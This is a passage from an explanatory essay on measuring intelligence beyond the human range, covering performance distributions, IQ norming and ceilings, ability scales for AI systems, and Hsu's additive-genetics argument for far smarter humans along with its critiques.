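A more extreme view is that performance follows a power law, a curve whose right tail shrinks much more slowly than that of a normal distribution. The statistician Alfred Lotka proposed one for scientists in 1926, when he found that the number of authors with N papers was roughly proportional to 1/N². In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) extended the claim to performance in general. They examined 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, 633,263 people in total, and found that a power law fitted much better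 than a normal distribution. In their largest study, of 490,185 researchers, the power law fitted much better in all 54 fields.

Critics replied that the data made this result likely. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argued that the extreme skew may have come from the measures, and listed seven conditions a measure must meet to reveal the shape of the job performance distribution. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, considers the critics' main point to be about sampling only the upper tail. If the data include only people above the peak of a bell curve, the curve starts high and falls to the right, so it looks heavily skewed even though the whole population is symmetrical. The study of researchers had this weakness because it included only people who had published in one of the top five journals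 in their field.

The comparison was also too narrow. When most people have one or two papers and a few have dozens, a power law easily fits better than a normal distribution, but so would a lognormal curve. *Leaky Pipelines*, a note on the website Gwern.net, points out that claims of power laws often omit the comparison with a lognormal, which sometimes fits better. Jørgensen found that a lognormal curve fit programmers best on ten of the 21 tasks, and that a power law with an exponential cutoff, which falls faster at the top than a pure power law, fit best on ten others. A 2017 analysis of 229 sets of performance data, co-authored by Aguinis, found that curves with this kind of exponential tail best described 75 per cent of them.

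Human output has a long tail, but it can't follow a pure power law all the way up, because people have limited time and energy. Under Lotka's formula, one author in a million would write about 600,000 papers, or 28 a day for 60 years.

### How much of a ratio is ability

General ability accounts for only part of these differences. Schmidt and Hunter report that, in a study of more than 32,000 employees, tests of general mental ability correlated with job performance at 0.23 in completely unskilled jobs and 0.58 in professional and managerial ones, after corrections that raise the figures. At 0.58, someone two SDs above average in ability would average 1.16 SDs above the mean in performance. The study mostly used supervisors' ratings to measure performance. If output is related to ability in the same way, this person would produce about 56 per cent more than average in a complex job, compared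 with 96 per cent more for someone two SDs above average in output itself.

Motivation, training and luck explain much of the rest, though luck is not the only factor, at least in science. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications, and early success in a scientific career predicts lifetime output even after allowing for luck.

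Training is harder to separate from ability. Among Jørgensen's developers, those with more years of experience were no more productive, and in the largest sample they were slightly less so. But all of them had learned to program. Most people have not and would produce nothing on these tasks. Including them would make the ratio between the best and the worst infinite, but that would mostly reflect who had taken up programming.

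Measuring only top performers can also make the range look too narrow. *Productivity of a Scientist* contrasts the spread in how many papers scientists publish with the 100 metres final at the 2016 Olympics, in which the first three runners finished in 9.81, 9.89 and 9.91 seconds, and treats the small gaps as typical of competition. But Olympic finalists are the fastest few people out of millions, and the three most productive scientists might also be close together.

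One of Jørgensen's tasks shows how much the ratio can depend on whether failures are counted. Only 15 of 100 developers completed the task to an acceptable standard. Among those 15, a developer at the 90th percentile was 1.26 times as productive as one at the 10th, about the same as Wechsler's ratio for height. The task was hard enough to exclude nearly everyone who would have been slow at it. If the 85 who failed are counted as having zero productivity, the ratio has no upper limit.

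### Past the best human performer

Unlike IQ scores, ratios of time or output can also measure performance better than any human's. If a machine did a programmer's work in a tenth of the best person's time, Jørgensen's measure would apply unchanged.

The ratio between the best and worst human performers doesn't predict how far performance can extend beyond the human range. Wechsler found that, of a thousand people ranked from lowest to highest jump, the 999th jumps about twice as high as the 2nd, but that ratio doesn't indicate how high a kangaroo can jump or a rocket can fly. The measurements also don't show the most that a human could do. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a post on the website of Genetics and Human Agency, a project led by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, notes that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean present ability. Turkheimer compares an IQ score to the number of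 suitcases now in a car's boot, not the number that would fit.

In Shockley's model, the ratio between the best and ordinary scientists' output doesn't determine how far a mind could surpass the best scientist. Suppose that an ordinary scientist has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of the eight steps and the best scientist has a 90 per cent chance. The best then publishes about 110 times as much for the same number of attempts. But the best scientist already succeeds in 43 per cent of attempts, so a mind that never failed at any step would publish only 2.3 times as much as the best, unless it made more attempts. Now suppose that the chances are 5 and 9 per cent. The best scientist is still 110 times as productive as the ordinary one, but a mind that never failed would be about 230 million times as productive as the best. Measurements of output alone can't distinguish these two cases.

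The model suggests that a mind could produce far more than the best human without being enormously better at any one thing. Being 50 per cent better at all eight steps would again multiply output by about 26, provided that the best human's chances of success at each step are low enough to leave room for the improvement. But a severe weakness at one step could offset most of the gains from the others. A mind twice as good as the best scientist at seven of the steps, but only a hundredth as good at the eighth, would publish just 1.28 times as much.

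## Whether IQ and standard deviations can describe minds beyond the human range

IQ measures a person's rank among other people, so it doesn't extend beyond the human range the way a measure of output can. Yet predictions about minds beyond that range often use IQ points or standard deviations, as if the scale that separates an average person from a brilliant one continued upwards.

### How a raw score becomes an IQ

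A raw score is the number of points a person earns on a test. It means little on its own, since the publisher could have written easier questions. The publisher therefore gives the test to a norming sample, a group chosen to resemble the whole population. Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, describe the usual next step. The publisher works out what proportion of people of the same age score below each raw score, then finds the point on a normal curve with that proportion below it. If p is the proportion and Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns it into a number of SDs, then:

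IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Someone who outscores 91 per cent of people is 1.34 SDs above the mean, which gives an IQ of 120.

The Wechsler tests convert raw scores to IQ in two stages. They first convert the raw score on each subtest to a scaled score, with a mean of 10 and an SD of 3, and then convert the sum of the scaled scores to an IQ. In Pearson's *WAIS-5 sample score report* (2024), a raw score of 31 on Similarities, where people explain what two words have in common, becomes a scaled score of 14. The same raw score becomes only 13 when compared with the scores of people aged 20 to 34.

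Age matters more for children. In the tables for the children's version in *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), 43 points on Similarities earn a scaled score of 27 at age six and 20 at age eleven. *Continuous Norming Approaches* describes a gain of six IQ points from ageing one month, which can happen when a publisher uses too few age groups or makes them too small.

IQ scores form a bell curve because test makers convert raw scores to fit one. Raw scores can bunch up at either end, as Lenhard and colleagues point out, but the conversion still stretches them into a normal shape. The curve is therefore not evidence that intelligence itself is normally distributed.

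### Where the scale runs out

IQ tests have few very hard questions. Silverman's *The Measurement of Giftedness* quotes an interview in which Elizabeth Hagen, who helped write the fourth edition of the Stanford-Binet, explained why. A test has to cover nearly everyone in a reasonable time, so it has no room for questions that 99.99 per cent of an age group would fail. Hagen had worked with some puzzles that only children in classes for the gifted could solve, and she thought they did not belong in the test.

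As a result, a few points at the top greatly change how rare a child's score appears to be. In the tables by Raiford and colleagues, a child who has just turned eleven and earns 41 of the 46 points on Similarities gets a scaled score of 18, and one who earns all 46 gets 23. On a normal curve, about one child in 260 would score 18 or higher, and about one in 136,000 would score 23 or higher. But the norming sample had only 2,200 children, or about 200 for each year of age.

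Test publishers usually cap scores before they become this speculative. The designers of the fourth Stanford-Binet planned a ceiling of 148 because their sample had too few children above it. They later extrapolated to 164, a score Silverman calls virtually unattainable. The most widely used adult test stops at 160, a score expected of one person in 31,574, according to Riot IQ's *What does an IQ of 160 mean*.

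Suppose a publisher had unlimited hard questions and tested all eight billion people alive. The most able person would be one in eight billion, which corresponds to 6.33 SDs above the mean on a normal curve, or an IQ of 195. *Visualising brightness*, which reproduces a table of IQ rarities, gives the same limit.

| IQ | SDs above the mean | Rarity of this score or higher | Expected number among 8 billion people |
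|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 182 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 253,000 |
| 180 | 5.33 | 1 in 21 million | 386 |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.1 |

Doubling the world's population would raise the highest possible IQ score by less than two points. The most able of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would score only about 201. A machine slightly better than everyone would get the same score as one vastly better, because either would rank first.

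Children who reach the ceiling of an ordinary test can be given one designed for older students. Silverman describes talent searches in which 12- and 13-year-olds take the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Children at the 97th percentile in mathematics for their age can score anywhere from 200, the lowest possible score, to 800, the highest. Hsu reports in Nautilus that among children who scored in the top 1 per cent on an early SAT, the top fifth were six times as likely as the bottom fifth to have a patent by middle age. Ability can therefore vary a great deal above the point where an ordinary test stops measuring it. But this method relies on a test designed for a more advanced group, and no group is more advanced than the most able adults.

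### Ratio IQs and extended norms

Most reported IQs above 200 come from an older formula, which divides a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplies by 100. Mental age is the age at which an average child does equally well. Riot IQ's *What does an IQ of 200 mean* gives the example of a girl, described by the psychologist Leta Hollingworth in 1939, who had a mental age of 20 at age 10 and therefore an IQ of 200. Marilyn vos Savant's score of 228, once a Guinness record, also came from a childhood test.

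A ratio IQ measures how early a child reaches a level that others reach later. Hollingworth's girl was extraordinary for her age, but her score meant she performed like an ordinary adult. The formula doesn't work for adults because average performance stops rising with age, so a 40-year-old can't have the mental age of an 80-year-old.

The same children get much lower scores on modern tests. Silverman reports on 20 children who averaged 173 on the old Stanford-Binet but 134 on the third edition of the Wechsler test for children. Another 25, who had scored between 170 and more than 235 on the old test, averaged 130 on the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet. Silverman thinks modern tests miss exceptional ability because their ceilings are too low and they give too much weight to speed. But some of the gap arises because the old test was normed earlier, when average performance was lower. Children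 picked for an extreme score on one test also tend to score closer to average on the next, because some of them were lucky the first time.

Extended norms keep the modern formula but credit points beyond the usual maximum. Raiford and colleagues raised the top scaled score from 19 to 28 and the top IQ to 210. When they rescored 108 highly gifted children this way, about 43 per cent got a higher IQ, but the highest IQ rose only from 156 to 162. The new scale extends far beyond what the samples could show. A scaled score of 28 is six SDs above the mean, or one child in a billion, and an IQ of 210 would be about one in nine trillion. Extended norms can show that one child solved more hard questions than another, but not how rare either child is.

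### Order, distance and quantity

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the comparisons their numbers allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal steps, like calendar years, but it has no true zero, so the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero.

An IQ test supports only a ranking, although its scores look like an interval scale. The steps from 100 to 130 and from 130 to 160 are equal because the publisher chose to fit scores to a normal curve. A publisher could instead have used the logarithm of rarity. One person in 2 scores above 100, one in 44 above 130, and one in 31,574 above 160, so on that scale the second step would be about twice as long as the first. Both scales would rank everyone in the same order, and nothing in the test results shows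 which spacing is right.

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a more basic objection in *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997). He argued that whether an attribute is a quantity is a question of fact, and that psychologists had assumed the answer without testing it. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, as we can show by laying two rods end to end and finding a third that matches them. Nobody knows how to do this with two people's intelligence. Indirect tests can check whether people's results fit together as an additive quantity would require, but psychologists seldom use them. Michell's point is that nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity, though it may be one.

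This hardly matters for most uses of IQ. An employer, for example, only needs to know whether people with higher scores tend to do better work. But it matters a great deal for the claim that a machine will be further above Einstein than Einstein is above a village idiot, because that claim compares two distances.

### What an IQ of 1,000 could mean

In Nautilus, Hsu suggests that ideal genes might produce people with IQs of around 1,000, based on an estimate that such people would be about 100 SDs above average. Taken literally, 100 SDs above average would be an IQ of 1,600. Hsu says it is "not at all clear that IQ scores have any meaning in this range". He is confident only that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

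An IQ of 1,000 can't be a rank. It is 60 SDs above the mean, which on a normal curve means one person in about 10⁷⁸⁴, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

A standard deviation (SD) could instead describe a difference in people's genes. Hsu counts the genetic variants that raise intelligence, and estimates that about 100 extra ones raise IQ by 15 points, or one SD. A count of variants has a true zero and can exceed the highest number found in anyone alive. This makes an SD a good unit of genetic difference, though not necessarily of difference in thinking.

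An IQ of 1,000 could also be read as a prediction about output. Suppose ability and output were the same thing, and the SD of output was 48 per cent of the average, as Hunter and colleagues found for complex jobs. If each SD adds the same amount of output, someone with an IQ of 1,000, which is 60 SDs above the mean, would produce 30 times as much as an average worker. If each SD multiplies output by the same factor, they would produce about 660 billion times as much. At two SDs above the mean, the two assumptions give 1.96 and 2.24 times the average, so it would be hard to tell from data on human workers which assumption is right.

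The physicist Lev Landau ranked his colleagues on a logarithmic scale. According to Hsu, it ran from 1 to 5, and physicists in each class had ten times the impact of those in the next, so class 1 had ten times the impact of class 2. Landau put Dirac in class 1, Einstein at 0.5 and, late in life, himself at 2. That gives Einstein about 3 times Dirac's impact and 32 times Landau's. The scale has no ceiling, and Hsu thinks it could extend well past Einstein, but it relies entirely on Landau's opinion of other physicists.

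### Scales based on correct answers and wins

Item response theory, which many modern test makers use, places people and questions on the same scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A person whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (b) has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73 per cent if θ is one unit above b, and 95 per cent if it is three units above. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point is arbitrary and the scale is at best an interval scale. The scale has no built-in maximum, so a mind that could solve half of a set of questions far too hard for any human would have a correspondingly high θ.

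A question that nobody has solved is hard to place on the scale, because we know only that its difficulty exceeds everyone's ability. Extending the scale past the best person would take a series of increasingly capable machines, each solving some of the questions that the previous one could not. Questions would also need to have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, and they often don't. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is harder for a person than recognising a cup, but for most of the history of computing, recognising a cup was harder for machines.

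Michell also noticed that, oddly, distances in the Rasch model depend on random errors. If everyone answered every question below their level correctly and failed every question above it, the results would give only a ranking.

Chess ratings use almost the same formula, with an opponent in place of a question. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated R_A has an expected score against a player rated R_B of:

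E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula works just as well above the best human, and chess programs have ratings far beyond any person's. But a rating covers only one game, and measuring it requires opponents who sometimes win or draw. If one player wins every game, the results can't show whether the gap is 1,000 points or 10,000. The game can also set a limit. In noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence could only draw against a child who plays without mistakes.

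The research group Epoch AI has applied a similar method to general AI systems. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to compare systems that took different tests. Epoch set the scale by giving the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These numbers look like IQs but do not show a rank among people. The index can keep rising past human performance as long as people write benchmarks that the best systems sometimes fail. However, it reduces many abilities to one number, and it can include people only if they take the same benchmarks.

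### Scales that apply to any mind

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that makes no reference to people. They imagine putting an agent, π, in every environment that a computer could simulate. In each environment μ, the agent earns an expected total reward V between 0 and 1. Its universal intelligence is a weighted sum of these rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

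K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The measure covers every possible agent and has a maximum, which only an ideal agent would reach. But nobody can calculate the measure, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any agent a computer could run scores close to the maximum under some choice of language. Choosing a language amounts to choosing how much weight each task gets, so this is a version of the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise.

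In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo sets out universal psychometrics, his attempt to develop tests that would suit people, animals and machines. He proposes defining a task's difficulty by the computing resources needed to find a solution, instead of by how many people fail. The difficulty scale could then extend past the human range. Researchers can estimate these resources for artificial puzzles such as letter series, but not for writing a good novel.

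*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical set of 18 scales, which Hernández-Orallo also worked on. They cover fields of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and other sources of difficulty such as a task's length. The language model GPT-4o used written guidelines to rate 16,108 test questions from 0 to 5 on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success.

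This solves a problem that Stephenson found in Wechsler's ratios, which depend on the mix of questions. On questions that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, the model Llama 3.1 405B got 62 per cent right, which put its ability at 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions many times would lower its score below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other AI systems to the study wouldn't change the ability figure either.

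Zhou and colleagues' scales have no upper limit in principle. But they place a question at level 5 if a random group of 100,000 people would almost always include someone who could answer it, and each further level requires a group ten times as large. Level 10 would need ten billion people, more than are alive. There are therefore too few people to define the highest levels, much as there are for very high IQs, and those levels would have to rest on some other standard. Zhou and colleagues also intend the scales as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3, but this is questionable because the doubling is in the logarithm of rarity.

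### IQ tests for machines

A machine can do well on an IQ test without being intelligent in other ways. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that scored around the human average on several IQ tests and could do almost nothing else.

Language models have much wider abilities, but their scores are still hard to interpret. In April 2025 the website Tracking AI reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 136 on Mensa Norway's public online test, but 116 on a test whose questions had never been online. The model may have seen the public questions or similar ones in training, though the two tests may also have differed in difficulty. The Mensa test only goes up to 145, so even a perfect score would not show how far a machine was beyond the best people.

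A person's score on pattern puzzles is informative because people who do well on them tend to do well on other mental tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this correlation has been found only in humans. Human brains share a design and develop in broadly similar ways, while AI systems differ in design, size and training. A general factor could still appear among AI systems, but it would summarise how those systems differ from one another and might not match the human factor. Zhou and colleagues note that two analyses of language models, done months apart, found different factors because the set of models had changed.

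Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways unfamiliar in people. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no human would, but people fall for optical illusions that might look just as ridiculous to another kind of mind. On their view, a strange failure doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. They also reject any single scale that ranks all minds by intelligence.

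Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument rules out a single number for how far a machine exceeds people, but a machine could still clearly exceed them. If it did better than the best human on every task, it would rank higher overall however we weighted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think machines are more likely to keep some weaknesses, in which case whether a machine was more intelligent overall would depend on the weights.

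### Intelligence as a ratio with a maximum

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that people who talk about scores such as an IQ of 1,000 misunderstand intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. By this definition, two systems that play chess equally well can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a hundred games to learn and the other a hundred million.

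Chollet has since argued that this conversion ratio has an upper bound, because there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of information. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He thinks the smartest people are not quite at the limit, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and memory.

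Knowing that a limit exists isn't enough to know how close people are to it. Yudkowsky thinks they are very far away, though neither he nor Chollet has measured the distance. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Even near the limit, small improvements can have large effects, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as in Shockley's model. A mind that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing a 1,000-step argument without a mistake. Raising its accuracy to 99.99 per cent per step raises that chance to 90 per cent.

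What a mind can achieve also depends on more than how efficiently it learns. A machine that learned no more efficiently than Einstein would be no more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but if it had a thousand times as much experience to learn from, it could know and do far more than he did.

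## The additive genetics argument for minds far above any yet born

In 2014 the physicist Hsu argued that the genetic variants people already carry could produce minds far above any yet born, perhaps 100 standard deviations above average. Thousands of variants each raise or lower intelligence slightly, and everyone inherits a roughly random mixture. Even the luckiest mixture so far has contained only a small excess of favourable variants. Someone with the favourable variant at every site would therefore be far above the observed range.

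### The calculation

Suppose that N sites in the genome affect intelligence. Each site has a favourable and an unfavourable version, every unfavourable version has the same frequency, p, and each one lowers the trait by the same small amount. The number of unfavourable versions a person carries then behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

average = Np

SD = √(Np(1 − p))

The best possible genome has no unfavourable versions, so it differs from the average genome by Np of them. Dividing by the SD gives the distance in SDs:

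Np / √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np / (1 − p))

If N is 10,000 and p is 0.5, an average person carries 5,000 unfavourable versions and the SD is 50, so the best genome is 100 SDs above average. If p is 0.1, the average is 1,000 and the SD is 30, so the best genome is only 33 SDs above average.

Hsu reaches the figure of 100 by a shortcut that leaves out p. He takes the SD to be √N, or 100 versions, and gives the best genome 10,000 more favourable versions than average. At p = 0.5 both numbers are twice what they should be, so the errors cancel. But his own toy model uses p = 0.1, for which the answer is 33. (People carry two copies of each site, and counting both would multiply all these distances by 1.41.)

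The model also explains why nobody like this has ever lived. Hsu guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was 6 SDs above average. At p = 0.1, he would still have carried 820 unfavourable versions, against 1,000 for an average person. The chance of carrying none is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁴⁵⁸, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The absence of such a person is therefore no evidence that the genome wouldn't work.

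### Unequal effects, fewer sites and the environment

Real variants differ in effect size. Rajon and Plotkin (2012), in *The evolution of genetic architectures underlying quantitative traits*, simulated populations for 50 million generations and found that traits under moderate natural selection came to depend on many sites with very different effects. They put human height in this group. Unequal effects shorten the distance to the best genome, because a few large effects produce much of the spread among people but a much smaller share of the total available gain. If c is the SD of the effects divided by their average, the distance shrinks by a factor of √(1 + c²).

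Fewer sites also bring it closer, though only by a square root, so a quarter of the sites gives half the distance.

The formula measures distance in genetic SDs, which are smaller than the SD of intelligence because people also differ for non-genetic reasons, such as their environment. If additive genetic effects account for half the variance in intelligence, one genetic SD is √0.5, or about 0.71, of an SD of intelligence.

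| Assumptions | Best genome if p = 0.1 | Best genome if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equal sites, all variation genetic | 33 SDs | 100 SDs |
| 2,500 sites instead of 10,000 | 17 SDs | 50 SDs |
| Effects that vary as much as their average (c = 1) | 24 SDs | 71 SDs |
| Half the variation additive | 24 SDs | 71 SDs |
| All three changes together | 8 SDs | 25 SDs |

In every row the best genome exceeds the 6.3 SDs expected of the most able person alive, though not by much with all three changes and p = 0.1.

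### How many variants there are

Hsu estimated N using DNA and test scores from several thousand people. He compared them in pairs, expecting that the more two people differed in ability, the more places their DNA would differ. The number of extra differences per SD of ability estimates the SD in the formula, which is roughly √(Np) when p is small.

The answer was about 40, which implies 8,000 to 16,000 sites if p is between 0.1 and 0.2. Hsu rounds this to 10,000. But any two people in the sample differed at about 261,000 of the places tested, give or take 1,500. Averaging over all the pairs only reduced this noise to between 50 and 100, which is still too large for 40 to be a real measurement.

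Hsu concludes that N can't be much larger than 10,000, because a larger N would have produced a clear signal. This bound is loose, since N grows with the square of the signal. A signal of 100, at the upper end of the noise, would have meant 50,000 to 100,000 sites.

There is better evidence that N is at least in the thousands. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu points out that the largest effect researchers had then found was less than one IQ point. If every unfavourable version cost a full point and had a frequency of 10 per cent, it would take 2,500 of them to produce an SD of 15 points.

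A later estimate comes close to Hsu's number. *Unraveling the shared genetics of common epilepsies and general cognitive ability* (Karadag, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 11,200 common variants account for 90 per cent of the heritability that common variants explain. The estimate is based on results from 269,867 people and a statistical model of how effects are spread across the genome.

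That heritability is only 0.19, however, so the 11,200 variants account for about 17 per cent of the variation in test scores. For these variants, assuming equal effects and p = 0.1, Hsu's formula gives 35 genetic SDs, or only 15 ordinary SDs. With p = 0.5, it gives 44 ordinary SDs. Rarer variants would add to both figures.

The value of p matters as much as N, and Hsu's data suggest that it is low. Pairs of people who were both below average had more genetic differences than pairs who were both above average, as we would expect if the rarer version at each site is usually harmful. In the model with p = 0.1, two people who are both 3 SDs below average differ at about 1,960 sites, compared with about 1,640 for two people who are both 3 SDs above.

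### Why differences between people look additive

All of these figures assume that the effects of genetic variants add up. Hill and colleagues found that most genetic variance in most traits is additive. They also compared twins on 86 traits and found an average correlation of 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. Identical twins share every combination of variants, while fraternal twins share far fewer, so strong interactions should make identical twins more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. Similar upbringing lowers that ratio, but Hill and colleagues think the two effects are unlikely to cancel so neatly.

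However, genes that interact can still produce additive variance. Hsu gives two reasons. The first is that combinations of rare variants are very rare. If two variants each have a frequency of 1 per cent, only about one person in 10,000 has both, so even a strong interaction between them hardly affects the differences among people.

The second reason is that, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of variants, selection acts mainly on variants that help in almost any company. The statistician Ronald Fisher expressed this in his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Hsu writes as:

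rate of increase in average fitness ≈ additive genetic variance in fitness

Fitness here means success in leaving offspring, relative to the population's average. If the additive SD of fitness is 10 per cent, the variance is 0.01, and selection raises average fitness by about 1 per cent per generation.

The theorem also implies, less conveniently for Hsu, that selection uses up additive variance as the best variants spread to everyone. According to *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection*, the heritability of lifespan and number of offspring in wild female red deer is zero, while that of leg and jaw length is much higher. Human intelligence still has substantial additive variance, which suggests that selection for it has been weak or inconsistent, or that new mutations keep replacing the variance that selection removes.

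The way geneticists calculate additive variance also tends to make it large. They first fit the straight line that explains as much variation as possible, then count only what is left over as interaction. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, reversed the order. They analysed the heights of 5,497 people as if one version of each variant completely masked the other, and then as if variants worked only in randomly chosen pairs. Each model explained at least as much of the variation in height as the additive one. They argue that a good additive fit doesn't show that genes act additively, though they don't recommend either alternative model.

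*Beneath the surface of the sum*, an online essay, makes the same point with simulated traits in which variants act only through interactions, yet most of the heritability still looks additive. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* reports that interactions increased the additive variance of most traits in monkeyflowers. So an additive effect measured today may partly depend on which other variants are common, and Hsu's best genome would change thousands of those at once.

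### Whether the effects would keep adding up

The geneticist James Crow thought that breeders could ignore interactions. In a 2010 paper that Hsu quotes in *Epistasis vs additivity* (2011), Crow says that developmental biologists see interactions everywhere because they study genes with large effects. Breeders deal with many small effects, which are nearly additive for the same reason that a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. In mathematics, a Taylor series describes a smooth curve near a point as a straight line plus corrections that grow with the square, cube and higher powers of the distance from that point.

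*Why Epistasis Is Important for Selection and Adaptation* (Hansen, 2013) uses the same mathematics to argue against Crow. The straight line fits because individuals in a population are genetically similar. When selection moves a population a long way, the corrections to that line grow, even if variation looked additive at every step. Crow is right that each change is small, but Hsu's best genome requires at least a thousand changes, whose total is not small.

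Even a very slight departure from a straight line matters. The table below compares a straight line with a gentle curve of diminishing returns, 25(1 − e^(−x/25)), and one of increasing returns, 25(e^(x/25) − 1), where x is the number of genetic SDs above average.

| Genetic SDs above average | Straight line | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
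| 15 | 15 | 11.3 | 20.6 |
| 33 | 33 | 18.3 | 68.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 24.5 | 1,340 |

Among living people, the bend in either curve would account for less than 0.1 per cent of the genetic variance. No study of relatives could detect that, and it would not show up in IQ scores because they are fitted to a bell curve. Yet at 33 SDs, the value on one curve is nearly four times the value on the other.

Gains speed up if favourable variants tend to strengthen each other, and slow down if they tend to weaken each other. If the interactions have no overall direction, they cancel out, and Hansen reports simulations in which such a population behaved additively for hundreds of generations. Some favourable variants may also become harmful as others change, in which case the best genome would not contain all of today's favourable versions.

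Hansen cites examples in both directions. Interactions among four sites increased the response in chickens bred for body size, while interactions worked against the change in selected mice. Le Rouzic (2014), in *Estimating directional epistasis*, says that geneticists rarely measure the direction of such interactions, so there is little evidence about it for human intelligence.

Simulation results depend on the interactions that researchers build in, so they don't settle the question. In *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data*, interactions raised the upward gain from about 8 SDs to 10. In *Family-based selection*, interactions slowed the gain, but the population reached a similar level after 100 generations. Barton argues in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* that the effect on the final change may be modest, and Hansen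 agrees that interactions may often not matter.

Height shows why the straight line can't continue forever. Hsu's method gave about the same number of variants for height as for intelligence. One SD of height is about 7 centimetres, so 33 SDs would make a person about 4 metres tall, and 100 SDs nearly 9 metres. Bones and hearts would fail long before that. Intelligence may have similar limits, such as the brain's energy supply, but nobody knows how many SDs away they are.

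### Side effects

The biologist PZ Myers attacked Hsu's argument in a blog post, *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*. His main objection is pleiotropy, the effect of one variant on several traits. He imagines a designer who chooses every part of a car only for speed, including the seats and the steering, and ends up with one nobody could safely drive. Myers thinks an embryo built this way would probably die within days.

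In Hsu's model, if another trait has a genetic correlation of 0.1 with intelligence, moving intelligence by 33 SDs moves that trait by roughly 3.3 genetic SDs. Many bodily traits, such as blood pressure, work best near the middle of their range, so a shift that large in either direction could be harmful. There may be dozens of such traits. This objection is stronger than Myers's objection about the car because it holds even if each variant alone does almost no harm.

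Karadag and colleagues estimate that nearly all of the roughly 2,900 variants that affect generalised epilepsy also affect cognitive ability. The version that helps cognition raises the risk of epilepsy at about 42 per cent of these sites and lowers it at the rest. Choosing the version that helps cognition at every site would therefore probably reduce the overall risk, even though about 1,200 of those choices would raise it.

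One good reply to Myers is that a designer could leave out the variants with the worst side effects, and the gain would shrink only in proportion to the number left out. In the model with p = 0.1, changing half of the sites would still give a gain of 17 SDs.

The other reply is that when p is low, the best genome is closer to ordinary genomes than Myers suggests. At p = 0.1, an average embryo would need only 1,000 changes, each to a version that 90 per cent of people already have, whereas Myers pictures half its genes being replaced. About a third of people would carry the favourable version at any ten given sites, so a harmful interaction among a few of those versions would already affect many people. At p = 0.5, only about one person in 1,000 would carry all ten. The smaller figure of 33 SD is therefore more trustworthy than the 100 SD figure. But evidence from people alive today can't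 show what happens when nearly all 10,000 sites are favourable.

### Hsu's reply from breeding

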